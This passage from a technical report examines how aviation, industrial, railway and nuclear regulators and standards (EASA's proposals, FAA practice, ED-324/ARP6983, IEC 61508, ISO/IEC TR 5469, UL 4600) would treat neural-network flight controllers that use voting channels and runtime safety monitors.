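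Engineers could strengthen the weak step by calculating the recovery region for the worst possible ice and using it on every flight. The monitor would then switch earlier, even in clean air, and the aircraft would benefit less from the networks' better response to gusts. Engineers could also use an ice detector to choose between two regions, but the detector would then have to meet level A as part of the monitor.

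### EASA's proposed rules

EASA is writing rules for AI in aviation in two steps. It published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). This proposal contains general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will apply to individual areas of aviation. Public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

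EASA grades AI by how much it does without a person. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E. A network that moves the elevator 50 times a second would be at Level 2 or 3. EASA's first proposal for regulating AI covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to the agency's notice, reprinted by Avionics and Testing Innovations as *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. It could therefore apply to a network that learned by imitating recorded flights and operates under a pilot's oversight, but not to one that learned by trial and error in a simulator.

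EASA (2026) released its latest concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026. It adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The consultation ended on 12 August. A concept paper shows what EASA expects to require but is not binding.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog article about the opening chapters of the concept paper, describes two ideas relevant to a mixed vote. The first is to lower the assurance level by one for AI that makes operations safer overall. This would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, so it would probably not help an elevator controller. The second is an independent "operational oversight system" that would do the job of a person watching the AI in some Level 3 applications. This resembles a runtime monitor, but the article does not explain what the system would have to detect or how much it would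 have to differ from the AI.

EASA's overview, written for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, has no rule for redundant or dissimilar channels. It discusses monitoring for changes in performance, data and cyber threats after a system enters service, but not a component that overrides a bad command in flight. For AI tools that organisations use on the ground, EASA thinks a tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a level A monitor could justify less reliance on a network, but a second network trained on the same data would hardly count as independent verification.

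Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, described stricter limits in 2025. EASA would at first accept only AI components that contained no level A or B items and that learned from labelled examples before entering service. It would also not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network was one part of a larger system. If this also ruled out credit for a monitor, a network could not be part of a level A elevator function. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss whether a level A monitor outside the AI component would change this.

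EASA's guidance could also make diverse hardware more expensive. The computer that runs the network in flight has to match the one the manufacturer validated, and any change requires an analysis of which evidence still applies. If each of the three channels used a different accelerator, the manufacturer would have to show for each accelerator that the installed network behaved like the trained network.

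### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications, leaving general rules until later. In a trial project, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA approved a way for Collins to show compliance, but gave the network no reduction for being part of a larger system. One of the three writers works for Collins, so this is partly an applicant's account. The case provides little evidence about a network that moves an elevator without waiting for a pilot's decision.

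For initial approvals, the FAA will accept only networks that stay fixed after deployment. It also expects applicants to measure properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs. All six properties that Bezzecchi and colleagues list describe a single model, so they don't include how often two models make the same error, which a manufacturer would need to know to assess a voting system.

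An earlier FAA-sponsored report, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (2023), also concentrated on the finished product. It explored the use of three "overarching properties". *Intent* means that the defined function matches what the aircraft needs. *Correctness* means that the implementation performs that function in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the implementation beyond that function causes no unacceptable effect. Innocuity is much harder to show for a neural network than for conventional software. An engineer can look for unnecessary code and examine what it does, but a network's unwanted behaviour may come from the same weights as its useful behaviour.

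A joint European and American committee has been writing a standard known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a second development cycle to the usual one. Engineers first define the data, train the model and verify it, and then install it in the aircraft's software or hardware and verify it again. The second verification matters because converting a network to run on a small flight computer can change it slightly.

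According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee planned the first release for mid-2026 and limited it to levels C and D because it had not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. EASA's list of its recent AI work, presented in September 2026, does not mention the standard.

The first condition of Fenn and colleagues sets level C as the minimum, so the standard could provide the missing method for showing that a network behind a level A monitor meets it. The standard would not support a vote in which one network had to reach level A or both had to reach level B. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, EASA worried that the standard would come too late for the agency's own rules, and the FAA thought it placed too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that flies.

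### Industrial and railway standards

The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels, which also set numerical reliability targets. Aviation's levels grade the rigour of development, so an engineer cannot simply convert one scale into the other. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI as a technique for correcting faults but recommends against it at safety integrity level 2 and above. It gives no method for developing a neural controller.

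IEC 61508 has its own form of architectural credit. If two sufficiently independent elements each meet the development requirements for one level, and only a fault in both can cause a failure, the designer may claim one level higher for the combination, but no more. For a 2oo3 vote, the pair test gives the same result as in aviation. Two networks can defeat the vote together, so they must be independent of each other even if the third channel is conventional.

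ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, addresses AI in safety functions more directly. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can use existing safety standards for the first class and need additional methods to fill the gaps for the second, while no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that affects it only indirectly. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance.

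A network's classification could depend on the system's layout. A network that can outvote a conventional channel makes decisions within the safety function. If a conventional safety layer can always override the network, the designer can try to confine the safety function to that layer, but would still have to show that the network cannot disable the layer or feed it false information.

The railway standard EN 50129 does not accept redundancy as a defence against systematic errors. In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022) considered whether the gap could be filled by UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that requires developers to support a structured safety case with evidence. UL 4600 does not require conventional programming for every function, so a developer can argue that a neural obstacle detector is safe.

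In one study, researchers designed an autonomous train controller on paper, assessed it against the standard, and concluded that driverless freight and metro trains using the design could be certifiable. The study was a thought experiment, and no regulator approved a train as a result. UL 4600 gives developers a way to present a safety argument, but they still have to support its claims. For example, a developer could state the study's assumption of independent detectors in a UL 4600 safety case, where an assessor could question it.

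### Nuclear rules on common-cause failure

Nuclear regulators require designers to consider what would happen if a hidden design fault disabled all redundant channels at once. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks applicants for digital safety systems to assess this risk and, where necessary, to show that a different system could perform the safety function or limit the consequences. This guidance covers digital technology in general and has no separate method for trained networks. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding principles for AI in nuclear applications.

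Three copies of one network clearly share any hidden fault of the kind these rules address. Adding a conventional channel protects against such a fault only if that channel can shut down the reactor by itself, as the simple channel at Sizewell B can, so that two networks cannot outvote it.
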